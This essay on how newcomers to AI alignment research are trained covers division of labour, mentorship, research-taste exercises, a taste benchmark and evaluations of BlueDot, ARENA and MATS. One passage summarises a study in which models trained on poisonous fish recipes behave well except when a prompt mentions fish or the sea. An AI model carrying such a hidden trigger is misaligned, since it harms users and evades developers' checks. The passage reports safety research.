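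Kitcher also gave a real example, continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thought geology was better off because they did, even if each of them was being unreasonable.

Suppose ten trainees have to choose between agendas A and B. If *n* people work on an agenda, its chance of success is

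*P*(1 − e^(−*n*/4))

where *P* is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. This is one of the formulas Kitcher used. The first person adds the most, each later person adds less, and the chance never exceeds *P* however many people join. With all ten on A, the chance of success is 0.46. With seven on A and three on B, A has a 0.41 chance and B a 0.16 chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.59 × 0.84, or about 0.51.

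The gain depends on how the agendas are related, as the table shows.

| Trainees on A and B | Success of one tells us nothing about the other | At most one can succeed | B can succeed only if A does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods could not both succeed, which makes splitting the group look especially good. But if B can succeed only when A does, the three people on B add nothing to the group's chance of success. A syllabus with eight agendas may therefore offer less variety than it seems to if all eight depend on a model behaving in deployment as it did in testing.

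In the independent case, any split from 8 and 2 to 6 and 4 gives nearly the same result, and the first person to move from A to B provides about half of the possible gain. An organiser doesn't need good estimates of each agenda's prospects to see that leaving one empty is a mistake.

Each of the three people on B, however, could raise their chance of belonging to a successful agenda from 0.16 to 0.43 by moving to A. If trainees care only about being on a successful agenda, they will all choose A. Kitcher suggested that less noble motives can help. If everyone wants a prize that each member of a successful group is equally likely to win, a crowded group becomes less attractive. With eight people on A and two on B, nobody gains by moving, and the chance of at least one success is 0.499, very close to the best possible. Students looking for a job or a reputation have a similar reason to consider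 a less popular agenda, although employers may prefer the skills that the popular one teaches.

A lone newcomer can still be stuck if an agenda needs several people before it gets anywhere. Kitcher had a second formula for this. If four people are enough to realise an agenda's full potential, then for up to four people it becomes

*P*(3*n*² − *n*³/2)/16

If all ten trainees work on A, its chance of success is 0.5 and each trainee's expected share of the prize is 0.05. A trainee who moved to B alone would have only a 0.047 chance, so nobody moves. But if two moved together, B's chance would be 0.15, and each would have an expected share of 0.075, which is better than staying on A. Kitcher's solution relied on laboratory heads, who can move a whole group of graduate students into a new area. A fellowship mentor with two or three fellows can do much the same.

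None of this requires individual students to be generalists. Suppose it takes a fifth of a person's time to learn either agenda well enough to contribute. Under the first formula, seven specialists on A and three on B have a 0.46 chance of at least one success. If all ten learn both and divide their remaining time in the same proportion, the chance falls to 0.40, because each person spends twice as much time learning. A short survey could still help. Assuming that learning an agenda takes no time, a survey that took 5% of each person's time and led three of them to choose B would give a chance of just under 0.50, compared with 0.46 if everyone had gone straight to A. This suggests giving newcomers enough breadth to choose well and spread out, and then letting most of them specialise.

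### When everyone reads the same syllabus

People also have to avoid giving up on a good agenda too soon, and it can help if they don't all see the same results. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used computer simulations of scientists choosing between methods. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better so far, observes how well it works, and shares the result with some of the others. Nobody learns more about a method unless someone is using it. If the better method does badly at first by chance and everyone hears about it, they may all switch to the worse one and never discover their mistake. If some scientists don't hear about these results, they keep using the better method and may collect the evidence that eventually corrects everyone. Zollman found that communities were sometimes more reliable, but slower, when members knew less about one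 another's results.

For example, suppose a small first test of a good agenda gives a discouraging result 30% of the time. If every newcomer relies on the same test, there is a 30% chance that they all drop the agenda. If five groups each run their own test and don't share results, the chance that all five drop it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But if a bad agenda looks promising in 30% of first tests, the chance that at least one of the five groups wastes more time on it is 83%, compared with 30% if everyone relies on one test.

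*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that this effect depends on the model's settings. Limiting communication helped when learning was difficult, for example because there were few scientists, small samples or little difference between the methods. When learning was easier, communication did little harm. Alignment seems closer to the difficult case, since many agendas have only a handful of researchers and a few experiments. Alignment researchers also disagree about which results count as success, whereas the simulated scientists always know whether a method worked.

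If every newcomer reads the same syllabus, they all see the same early results. BlueDot may have had good reasons to drop agent foundations from its course, but if every other course did the same, few newcomers would be left to find evidence that the decision was wrong. A course designer who worries about this could delay communication between students without preventing it. All students could study the same material on definitions, experimental controls and well-known mistakes. Each discussion group could then spend three weeks on a different agenda and try a small experiment or write an objection before hearing the other groups' verdicts and comparing findings.

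### Students who leave their mentor's topic

There is some large-scale evidence on whether staying in one agenda is good for the individual, though it comes from established sciences. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used academic family trees to connect mentors with the people they trained, covering nearly 40,000 scientists and more than 1.1 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It compared mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who did not but had similar records and similarly promising students. Students who trained with a future prizewinner before the prize could not have been attracted by it, so any difference was more likely to reflect what they had learned.

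These students were two to four times as likely as their matched counterparts to have an outstanding career. Brian Uzzi told Chemistry World that this meant winning a prize of their own, election to the US National Academy of Sciences, or being among the most cited 25% of scientists in their field. But the students who did best studied original topics rather than their mentor's, and wrote at most a small fraction of their papers with the mentor.

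The study does not show that a newcomer should avoid a mentor's agenda. Everyone in it had a mentor, so Ma and colleagues could not say how people fare without a period of close training. Matching accounts only for differences that appear in the records. A confident and inventive student may be more likely both to choose a new topic and to win a prize, in which case telling an ordinary student to change topic would not have the same effect. Looking at successful careers also makes it easy to miss people who tried something original and left science early. Prizes and citations measure what a field admires, which is a poor guide to progress on alignment if Wentworth is right about streetlighting.

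*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) covers 18,856 biomedical researchers, many of them neuroscientists, who had both a graduate and a postdoctoral mentor. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more for their success than the graduate mentor. Researchers were also more likely to succeed if their mentors had different expertise and they combined the two in their own work. This study has similar selection problems, since it includes only people who reached a postdoctoral position. Still, both studies fit learning one approach thoroughly, then moving on or adding a second, and neither gives much support to a long survey at the start.

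### Fellowships and survey courses

A fellowship such as MATS usually places a newcomer in one mentor's agenda. The fellow gets a problem, a method and someone who can tell whether an odd result is interesting, and may leave with a paper. After three months, though, many fellows could not explain to a sceptic why anyone should prefer this agenda to the alternatives. They may also blame themselves when a project fails because of a flaw in the agenda. In Kuhn's normal science, people blame a failed attempt on the scientist rather than the theory, which makes sense when the theory has already solved many similar problems. A fellow whose experiment on debate fails may assume that a better researcher would have made it work, when the problem is with debate as a method.

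Survey courses teach too little about any one agenda. Someone who finishes BlueDot's course would struggle to check a surprising result in control or interpretability. The student may also prefer whichever agenda had the clearest reading, which is a poor basis for a choice that is hard to reverse. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) examines the practical difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another and concludes that fields need well-planned training and recruitment. An applicant who joins an interpretability stream mainly because it had a free place may still be working on interpretability five years later.

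The people who choose a fellowship's mentors therefore have some of the power that Kitcher gave to an imaginary ruler of science. If eight of ten mentors work on closely related agendas, 80% of the fellows will too, whatever they read beforehand. Organisers can broaden the range of agendas fellows work on more by recruiting a mentor from a neglected agenda, with places for at least two fellows, than by adding a week to the reading list.

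Fellowship mentors can add some breadth with little extra work by having each fellow try a rival method on the same question. A fellow testing debate could also give the same judges a single AI adviser, to see whether the second debater helps. The fellow would learn more about the limits of debate from this comparison than from a summary of twenty other agendas.

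## Can research taste be taught directly?

A fellow who compares debate with a single AI adviser might find that the second debater helps judges on history questions but misleads them on physics questions. The fellow then has to decide whether this is a discovery or a fault in the questions, and whether to spend another month on it. No tutorial covers that decision, which depends on a kind of judgement researchers call research taste. They often talk about taste as a gift. Nanda argued in 2025 that talent matters but that people mostly learn taste, and can learn it faster by working at it deliberately.

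### What taste includes

Nanda uses "taste" to mean the judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project, though people often use it to mean the ability to spot good problems. A researcher exploring a model has to decide which odd results to pursue. Someone testing a hypothesis needs an experiment that would come out differently if the hypothesis were false, and someone writing a paper has to choose the main claim from many findings. Nanda groups these together because he thinks getting better at one often helps with the rest.

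He also describes what these judgements feel like, which gives a beginner something to look for. Unexpected structure in a result excites him, and mess makes him want to look away. When a beautiful hypothesis that he wants to believe feels unstable, he asks where the unease comes from, works out what he would see if the suspected flaw were real, and designs an experiment to look for it. He considers the design bad if he can still think of many other explanations for whatever the experiment might show. When writing, he gets impatient with detail and cuts until another cut would lose something important.

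Nanda thinks taste has four ingredients. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or a waste of time. In interpretability, conceptual understanding means knowing how transformers work, what the main results are and what each technique can show. The strategic picture is a sense of which questions matter and what people have already tried. The last is conviction, which keeps a researcher going when experiments fail.

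Teachers already know how to help with some parts of research taste. Students can get conceptual understanding and much of the strategic picture from papers, courses and conversations with experts. Nanda regards conviction as largely a matter of personality. The remaining part, intuition, seems mysterious. He compares it to a neural network, which starts out useless and needs many varied examples before it produces good outputs. Feedback on big decisions takes months, so researchers get few examples of them and learn to design experiments well long before they learn to choose projects well.

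Nanda warns that trying to force good judgement early can backfire. This is probably partly because, as he finds, people usually feel sure of their ideas long before their intuitions are accurate. He often mentors people who start out too attached to flawed ideas and respond badly to criticism. Pressure to show taste gives a beginner even more reason to defend a first idea. Nanda doesn't want beginners to avoid bad ideas altogether, because watching an exciting idea fail is one of the best ways to correct overconfidence. But his guide advises leaving the big choices to a mentor at first.

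He also thinks taste from other fields often carries over poorly and can bring bad habits. Wentworth hopes to recruit physicists, but mainly for their applied mathematics. Both could be right, since a physicist may know useful mathematics but have a misleading sense of which results matter in alignment.

### L Rudolf L's interviews

L Rudolf L, a researcher who later trained at MATS, asked experienced people what mistakes a bright, technical newcomer trying to learn fast would make and either not notice or be unable to fix quickly. The answers came from several informal conversations and three structured interviews, including one with Nanda and one with Lauro Langosco, who had worked on goal misgeneralisation.

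L Rudolf L identified three important research skills from interviews: taste, communication, and suspicion of one's own results. Suspicion seems to be the quickest to learn. Many people apparently have it from the start or acquire it after one round of peer review, although some need more of it than they expect. Taste takes the longest and seems to explain most of the gap between junior and senior researchers. Nanda's account closely agrees, but it isn't independent support because Nanda was one of the three main interviewees.

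When L Rudolf L got stuck on some mathematics for a master's thesis, an hour with a supervisor who was a PhD student produced more progress than several hours alone. A professor then took fifteen minutes to find something that worked. Some of the difference came from speed and from knowing useful identities, but most of it seemed to come from a better sense of what to try next. Small differences in that sense compound over several steps. If a proof takes four steps, someone who picks the right move 80% of the time at each step succeeds in 41% of attempts, compared with 13% for someone who picks it 60% of the time.

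L Rudolf L also raises a good objection. If taste matters this much and grows with experience, scientists should keep getting more productive as they age, but they don't. Perhaps they get slower at mathematics and programming, or spend fewer hours on technical work. In alignment, taste may also go out of date, as a feel for sparse autoencoder experiments did after 2024.

### Exercises

Nanda's main exercise is to predict a mentor's answers. Before a meeting, the student writes down each question, such as whether to run experiment A or B, and the answer and reasoning they expect. When the mentor disagrees, the student asks what the mentor knew or considered that the student had missed. The student then paraphrases the mentor's argument and asks what is still wrong with the paraphrase. Nanda says paraphrasing is one of his most effective ways of learning from people.

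Suppose a student has a probe that seems to detect lies in a model's answers, and wants to ask a mentor whether to try it on a second model. The student predicts a yes, because results on two models are more convincing than on one. The mentor says no, and asks whether the false answers in the dataset are longer than the true ones. The mentor's reason is that one should rule out dull explanations, such as answer length, before checking how far a result generalises. Hearing this reason teaches the student much more than a bare "no" would, because it will apply to dozens of later decisions.

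A student without a mentor can practice on published papers. L Rudolf L suggests reading only a paper's motivation and writing down an experiment to test the idea, then reading the method and writing down a guess at the results. Nanda suggests also predicting the limitations, and asking why the researchers made each choice and what else they could have done. He warns beginners not to assume there was a good reason for everything, since even great papers contain careless work.

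This exercise is easy to do badly because published papers mostly report successes. If nine in ten report that the method worked, a student who always guesses "it worked" will be right 90% of the time without any taste. It is better to guess how large the effect was, or which of several controls weakened it most.

For their own work, students can keep a log. Before starting an experiment or a project, they write down what they expect and why they think the idea is good. Afterwards they write down what surprised them and what they would do differently, and ask whether the outcome came from luck, execution or judgement. Nanda suggests reviewing all this weekly. Students who attach probabilities to their predictions can also score them, for example with the Brier score, which is the average of

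(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability of success and *o* is 1 if the experiment worked and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A student who gives each of ten experiments an 80% chance, and sees five of them work, scores 0.34. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so this student's confidence made the predictions worse than useless.

One of the exercises for developing taste published by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, is essentially to have a more experienced researcher rate one's ideas. A student could write a paragraph on each of ten ideas, score them privately from 1 to 10, and spend the meeting on the two or three where the student's and the researcher's scores differ most. L Rudolf L estimates that an hour is enough for detailed feedback on ten ideas, while testing one idea with a large machine-learning experiment might take a month, and calls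 this a speed-up of about 7,000 times. That figure counts nights and weekends, and in working hours the speed-up is closer to 1,600 times.

Neither Nanda nor L Rudolf L measured whether students who do these exercises improve faster than students who only do research. The exercises resemble the worked examples and quick correction that help beginners in other subjects, but in those subjects the teacher knows the answer.

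### Wentworth's workshops

Wentworth tried to teach research skills directly to the fellows in his MATS stream in late 2022. They met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour each day. Rohan, a participant, described every session in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* so that others could repeat them. The table lists some of the workshops that are easiest to copy.

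| Workshop | What participants do | Who or what corrects them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball and cup | Work out where a ball will land after it leaves a curved ramp, asking for any measurements they need, and put a cup there, ideally succeeding on the first try | The ball |
| Misleading measurements | Read abstracts of experimental papers and explain how each experiment might fail to measure what its designers think | Nobody, unless someone reruns the experiment |
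| Reader's picture | Show a draft to a partner and compare the example the partner imagines with the one the writer intended | The partner |
| Boundaries | Spend ten minutes in a small group on a mathematical definition of an agent's boundary, then look for mistakes in one group's definition and ask what would go wrong if people relied on it | The other groups |
| Existing evidence | Find the closest real-world analogy to an alignment strategy, such as jury trials for debate, and ask how well it works | The historical record, if the analogy holds |
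| Idea feedback | Present a research plan | Wentworth |

Other sessions were closer to conceptual research. In one, participants imagined a computer that could run any program instantly and tried to write a program that would, for example, find the goals of a neural network, so that they would notice which parts they still couldn't write. In another, they opened a blank document and wrote down everything they knew about alignment. Rohan spent about an hour on this, thought it was a great exercise and wanted more time. In two more sessions, they took turns proposing and breaking alignment schemes, as in Builder/Breaker, and looked for failures that kept recurring.

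The experimental week went less well. Participants trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, calculated some properties of how its errors change with its parameters, and later ran more experiments to find out what they had measured. Rohan and some others did not get very far. Wentworth commented that a series of linear algebra lectures, recorded too late for this group, covered the parts people had found difficult. These participants lacked technique, and an exercise in interpreting results can't help people much while they are still struggling to produce them.

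Wentworth thought only one workshop had gone wrong because of how he ran it. Participants had to turn an intuitive claim into mathematics and prove it, but many only wrote a formal definition of a concept, without claiming that anything followed from it. Wentworth had run the workshop before with people who needed different help, and said he should have stressed that a conjecture needs one set of properties to assume and another to derive. He also said that many of the workshops had been too short, and that people can't tell from the descriptions which ones will help them, so they may have to try them all.

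This account comes from one participant, Rohan, who enjoyed the programme. It shows that people can run the exercises and that some of them produce interesting ideas, but not that anyone's later research improved. According to Rohan, most of the value of the idea feedback came from finding out what Wentworth considered interesting, which people could also learn by reading his posts.

### Counting the feedback

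A researcher who finishes a project every three months gets four outcomes a year. A student who makes three predictions a week about a mentor's views gets about 150. To see what this means for learning, suppose a student believes that half of their project ideas will work, when in fact only 30% would. After *n* outcomes, the standard error of the observed success rate is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / *n*)

With four outcomes, the standard error is 23 percentage points, so a year of projects will not reliably reveal an error of 20 points. With 21 outcomes, the standard error falls to 10 points, which is small enough for the student to be fairly confident that something is wrong. Collecting 21 outcomes takes more than five years of projects, or seven weeks of predictions.

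Students can also ask a mentor about both the projects they chose and the ones they rejected, which is useful because they never find out how the rejected ones would have gone.

However, the student who predicts a mentor is learning the mentor's taste, which may be wrong. Suppose that when the mentor chooses between two projects, the chosen one is really the better one with probability *m*, and that the student predicts the mentor's choice correctly with probability *c*. If the student's mistakes in predicting the mentor have nothing to do with which project is better, then a student who goes along with their own prediction picks the better project with probability

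*cm* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*)

If a mentor is right 70% of the time, a student who goes from predicting 60% of the mentor's choices to predicting 90% will go from being right 54% of the time to 66%, a large gain for a few months of practice. But more practice can't take the student past 70%, and if the mentor does no better than chance, neither will the student. The mentor's students will also tend to make the same mistakes, which is a problem in a field that needs people to try different things. The prizewinners' students who did best mostly left their mentors' topics.

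Students need actual results to correct the errors they pick up from a mentor, and they can get some of these before a whole project is finished. Nanda advises beginners to prefer projects in which they can test intermediate ideas quickly. A student who runs two short experiments a week, and writes down a prediction for each, can check about 100 predictions a year. This mostly improves judgement about experiments. It helps much less with choosing projects, where a mentor's opinion may be the only feedback a beginner can get.

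### Do experienced researchers agree?

If good researchers mostly agree about which projects are promising, it doesn't matter much whose judgments a student learns to predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a test for AI models that also gives some of the best evidence on how much human researchers agree.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had presented in Anthropic's fellowship programme. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, inferred a question that might have led to each one, and some editing and additions produced a final set of 45 questions. The same model then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in all. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. For each question, four of them gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence. They then discussed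 their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured each researcher's agreement with the two in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time. But among judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after talking to someone, agreement was 68%, compared with 59% for strongly confident judgements beforehand. The researchers may have learned when to trust their own judgement without agreeing more in general. But the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons, so the improvement could be noise.

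The benchmark uses only some of these judgements. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen answers 77% of the time on the 85 pairs where a comparison was possible. *TASTE*, a shorter version posted on LessWrong, also reports a more common measure, which counts only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Agreement was 83% by this measure, but only 50 pairs qualified.

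It would be a mistake to read 77% as the share of proposals that experts judge correctly. If each pair has a truly better proposal, and two researchers each identify it with probability *q*, independently of one another, they agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

This equals 0.77 when *q* is about 0.87, so researchers would be right more often than they agree. For the 53% agreement in the unfiltered data, *q* would be only 0.62. But researchers who share a fashion will agree even when they are all wrong, and their agreement is then weak evidence of accuracy. Nobody has carried out the 50 proposals to see which ones produce useful results.

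The disagreements themselves are more useful to a teacher than the headline figure. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
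| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More than a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions or gaps in knowledge. A course can address most of these, for example by having students restate a proposal before they criticise it. Experiments could in principle settle many of the disagreements about facts. Differences in weights can remain even then, because two people may understand a proposal perfectly, expect the same results and still disagree about whether those results are worth having. A student who predicts one mentor's weights will not necessarily be better at predicting another's.

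The sample probably overstates how much alignment researchers agree, since all ten did empirical work and compared empirical proposals. Wentworth would presumably have given many of the proposals low scores for reasons that never came up in these discussions. So researchers who do similar work, at least, seem to share some taste that can be taught, but they agree much more on clear cases than on close ones. Students could find the limits of this shared taste by asking a second mentor some of the same questions. If both mentors are confident and agree, the student has probably learned something about research. Otherwise, the answers may reflect only the mentors' personal views.

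### What the models got wrong

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 came first with 60%, and the others were all within the range that guessing could produce. The standard error of a 60% score on 92 pairs is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051

or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Even this is too narrow, because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals and are not independent. There is also a problem with looking at the winner. If 19 models all guessed at random, independently of one another, the best of them would be expected to score about 60%.

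Some signs suggest that Fable 5 was not guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the 69% and the 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. On those 18, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although both they and the human judges had been told not to focus on this. Removing the question improved the models' scores on these pairs by 17 points.

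Commenters on LessWrong thought the comparison with people was unfair to the models because only the researchers had discussed their answers. Baig and colleagues accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and thought neither people nor models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. Mentors who rate ten ideas in an hour have even less time.

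Baig and colleagues gave the models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, which is roughly what a student collects by predicting a mentor's judgments. The examples helped some models but not others, and the models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A student can make the same mistake, learning that the mentor likes linear probes but not when a linear probe is a good idea. This is why Nanda's exercise requires the reasoning as well as the answer. Mentors could also check for this mistake by occasionally presenting a bad proposal that uses one of their own favourite methods.

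### Labels other than expert opinion

Researchers have also tried to measure taste without asking experts for their preferences. *TastyBench* used how quickly papers gather citations, and found that leading models were quite bad at predicting this from summaries. It suggests that citations may be a flawed measure, and citations would be especially poor for judging alignment work if Wentworth is right about streetlighting.

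*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* turned the paper-guessing exercise into a test, using four alignment papers from 2026. A model saw a paper's main finding, with the follow-up experiments removed, and proposed up to 64 experiments that the researchers might have run next. Another model then judged whether any proposal matched one of the removed experiments. A matching proposal had to vary or control the same thing, but its predicted result didn't have to be right.

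Success depended more on the paper than on the model. Between them, the models found all eight hidden experiments for *Model Spec Midtraining* but only two of seven for *Conditional Misalignment*. In the main experiment of *Conditional Misalignment*, researchers trained models on a mix of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes. The trained models behaved well on standard questions but gave harmful answers when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The models guessing the hidden experiments correctly predicted that the researchers would vary the proportion of poisonous recipes and test whether further safety training removed the problem.

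The five experiments they missed all involved inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers ask for bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it when nobody asks. The researchers had found that the technique could fail in the same hidden way. Three of the models then tried again with one of the inoculation results added to their reading. They sometimes proposed the next most obvious experiment, but never found the two deeper ones in 35 attempts.

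A commenter who was building a similar test doubted the results because there were only four papers and few samples for each. The commenter had also found that many papers could reasonably have gone in several directions, which makes it hard to grade a guess. The test's creator made a similar point about the fish recipes, for which the models had suggested sensible experiments that the paper didn't include. One was to reverse the data, so that the fish recipes were harmless and the others poisonous, and see whether the trigger reversed too.

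Students who guess at a paper's experiments will run into the same difficulty. They can learn to predict standard controls fairly quickly, because those follow from the claim. Predicting the move to inoculation prompting takes knowledge of a different line of research, and perhaps some luck. A student who proposed the reversed recipes should not count that as a wrong answer. It would be better to ask a mentor which experiment would have taught the researchers more, or to try the reversed one, which needs only a new dataset and another training run.

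## What do the results of training programmes show?

Training programmes rarely test whether their graduates have become better at research. They mostly measure how many participants finished, how much they enjoyed the programme and how many found jobs afterwards.

### Reading courses

BlueDot has published more detail about its courses than most programmes have. Jones reported that 74% of participants in the March 2024 alignment course attended the last learning session, 39% attended the last project session, and 36% submitted a project. In the previous course, about a year earlier, roughly 44% reached the last learning session and 17% submitted a project. Eight-week online courses usually have completion rates of 2% to 15%, though most don't select their students or put them in small groups that expect them each week.

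Participants also rated the readings out of 5:

| Resource | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| All core resources (6,118 ratings) | 4.35 |
| Core and optional resources together (8,400 ratings) | 4.27 |
| Core videos | 4.5 |
| *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* | 3.9 |
| *How to get feedback* | 3.8 |
| *What is mechanistic interpretability?* | 3.7 |
| An article on the chip maker Nvidia | 3.7 |

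These ratings don't help much in choosing a syllabus, because 91% of the core resources scored above 4. Most of the very low ratings came from people who found a resource too easy or too hard, in about equal numbers.

*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reported that half the participants in the next course submitted a project, and that judges rated 56% of the submissions as high quality, up from 42%. So 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project, compared with 15% in March. Jones suggested this was because BlueDot had kept discussion groups together for the project phase and provided templates and examples. But BlueDot had also changed how it recruited its judges, so some of the increase in quality may have come from the grading. As in March, the session on interpretability was popular but too difficult for some participants. Jones thought most participants'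 research taste had gone from "poor" to "okay".

BlueDot Impact's *Is proposal feedback helpful?* reports a randomised experiment on one part of this course. Staff commented in detail on 41 randomly chosen project proposals and did not comment on another 40. The participants who got comments submitted 78% of their projects, and the others submitted 85%. The average total scores were 12.5 and 12.7 out of 20. None of the differences was statistically significant. All participants also got feedback from their group and its facilitator, so the experiment tested only the effect of additional comments. It was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect on submissions runs from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 10. Still, the staff had expected their comments to help at least a little, and without a comparison group they would probably have kept believing that.

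BlueDot Impact's best-known result, from *2022 AI alignment course impact*, is about careers. Staff judged from application forms that 18 of the 342 people they accepted in 2022, or 5%, already worked on AI safety. Two years later they looked everyone up online, sent out a survey, and counted 123 people who worked on it roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%. Looking people up was useful because it also covered those who didn't answer the survey.

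That is an increase of 105 people, but 85 of them had said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The course cost roughly £150,000, or about £440 per student. That is about £1,400 for each new person in the field if all 105 joined because of the course, and about £7,500 if only 20 did. Even those 20 might have joined anyway, because ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and might have changed the minds of many people who had no plans in January 2022 to work on AI safety.

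The later figures are less informative. BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters, a professional programme evaluator who was new to AI safety, pointed out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that BlueDot doesn't define "impactful role" or say how many people the percentage covers.

### Bootcamps

ARENA surveys its participants on the first and last days of the course. The table covers the two most recent courses that ARENA has reported on, both held in London in 2026. The figures are averages out of 10, except in the last row.

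| Measure | January–February (29 people) | May–June (26 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoyment | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Confidence in interpretability, before and after | 3.7, 7.0 | 3.7, 6.4 |
| Confidence in reinforcement learning, before and after | 4.0, 7.0 | 3.0, 6.0 |
| Confidence in evaluating language models, before and after | 4.5, 7.9 | 3.7, 7.3 |
| Confidence that AI safety is the right field, before and after | 8.3, 8.7 | 7.4, 8.7 |
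| Estimated time to learn the material alone | 9.4 weeks | 9.6 weeks |

Participants enjoyed the second course almost a point less than the first, but reported learning about as much. Which week of the second course looks best depends on the measure. Interpretability was the most popular subject, the favourite of nine of the 26 participants. Evaluations produced the largest gain in confidence, though only one person chose it as their favourite. Judged by how long participants thought they would have needed to learn the material alone, reinforcement learning was the best use of a week's teaching, at 3.3 weeks compared with 1.3 for evaluations.

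All of these are participants' opinions of themselves. ARENA asked people at the end of the second course how accurate their first answers had been. Most thought they had been about right, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would make the gains look bigger than they were. The more specific questions are probably more reliable. One was about confidence in building an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the average answer rose from 2.9 to 7.6. ARENA could check this by asking participants to build one, and it already gives applicants a coding test.

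At the end of the second course, six participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, two of them because they were at ARENA. Eight of the 26 participants were already doing AI safety work or fellowships when they arrived.

One participant said that ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than faster learning. If that is common, the exercises may matter less than having a deadline, a partner and a room to work in. A survey about the exercises can't separate their effect from the effect of those conditions.

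### Fellowships

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Its working analysis covered 106 of these, from people whose most recent cohort was one of the fourth to eighth. Across these cohorts, about 64% had published something since the programme, and about a third had a paper at a top conference. The share who had published was 77% for the fourth to seventh cohorts and 36% for the eighth, which had had much less time to publish.

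The employment figures are hard to use. In the analysis, 83% to 100% of respondents from each cohort work at an AI safety organisation, but the accompanying summary gives 50% to 80% or more. In one cohort, 94% reportedly work at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, so either the categories overlap almost completely or there is a mistake. The survey was also voluntary, and according to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

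Alumni also said how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The summary's conclusion that connections and credentials matter most is true only if the last three are added together. All four are good reasons for a newcomer to apply, but only the first is about teaching, since a reference can get someone a job without making them better at research.

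Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters by citing an older survey in which 78% of respondents said that one of their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure includes people who said only "possibly", and the survey had a response rate of 46%. Thomas-Walters was more struck by the 30% of alumni who said they would have taken part without a stipend, because people that keen might well have entered the field anyway. Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers sooner, and that some of its effects are large and specific. For example, Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he leads, would not exist without MATS.

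### How a useless course can look successful

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a course that teaches them nothing and impresses no employer. Of these, 200 are determined to work in AI safety, and 60% of them will be doing so in two years whether or not they are accepted. The other 800 are only curious, and 10% of them will end up in the field. The organisers are good at spotting determination, so the 100 people they accept are 80 determined applicants and 20 curious ones.

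Two years later, 48 of the determined graduates and 2 of the curious ones work in AI safety. None of the graduates did when they applied, so the organisers can truthfully report that the share rose from 0% to 50%. If they rely on a survey, and 70% of the graduates working in AI safety reply but only 30% of the others do, they will report a share of 70%.

| Comparison | Result | True effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
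| Graduates before and after the course | 0% and 50% | None |
| Graduates who answer the survey | 70% | None |
| Graduates and all rejected applicants | 50% and 17% | None |
| Graduates and the 100 applicants ranked just below them | 50% and 45% | None |

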